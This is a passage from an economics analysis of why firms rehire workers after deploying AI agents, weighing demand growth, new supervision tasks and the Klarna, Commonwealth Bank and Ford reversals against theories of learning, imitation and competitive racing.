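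Pay alone is probably not a large obstacle to rehiring. In Visier's data, rehired employees received an average rise of 5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for colleagues who had stayed, a difference of $3,000 a year on a salary of $100,000. A guarantee of job security could cost a firm more, because it would limit its freedom to automate the job again when a better agent becomes available.

### Rehiring without a mistake

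A firm may hire people after deploying an agent because it has grown. If an agent takes over 40 per cent of the work of a 100-person call centre, 60 people remain. If calls then rise by 32 per cent, as Klarna's active users did in a year, the centre needs 79 people and hires 19, even though the agent still does its planned share. In Robert Half's survey, 39 per cent of the managers who had reinstated roles cited increased business demand, and about as many cited institutional knowledge that AI could not replace. Managers could give more than one reason, so some may have cited both.

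New tasks can have the same effect. Someone has to review an agent's answers, handle the cases it passes on and correct the information it relies on. If the firm gives this work to a "customer service specialist", a survey may count the position as a similar role brought back. This would be a reversal if the firm discovered only later that the agent needed supervision, but not if it had planned the change from the start. In the same survey, 38 per cent of managers said the roles had needed more human oversight than they expected, which suggests a mistake.

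### Which predictions the cases fit

The Commonwealth Bank cut the jobs before it had learned anything from its own use of AI, but it corrected the decision as promptly as a firm learning that way would. None of the accounts shows that the bank was following another bank, or that other banks changed their plans when it reversed the cuts.

Klarna moved earlier than most companies, so it had few to imitate. Leggett suspects that it wanted to look efficient to investors before listing its shares in September 2025. If so, it was seeking approval. But Siemiatkowski admitted the mistake in May, four months before the listing, and a company concerned only with appearances might have kept quiet. Klarna later gave the assistant more work and used a few people for difficult cases, which looks more like learning from use.

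Ford changed course slowly, and its executives publicised the change once they had a good ranking to announce. This resembles the quiet retreat of a firm that wants approval, but the slow pace could equally reflect how long it takes to find 350 experienced engineers. There is also no sign that Ford adopted its quality tools because other carmakers had.

Employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, although some may be using AI as an excuse. If firms had cut jobs mainly because they inferred from one another's choices that AI could do the work, the well-publicised reversals of 2025 should have made many of them stop. Firms in a race would keep cutting, since each has reason to continue while its rivals do. But so would firms that had seen Klarna keep its assistant and thought the agents of 2026 were better than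 the one it launched in 2024.
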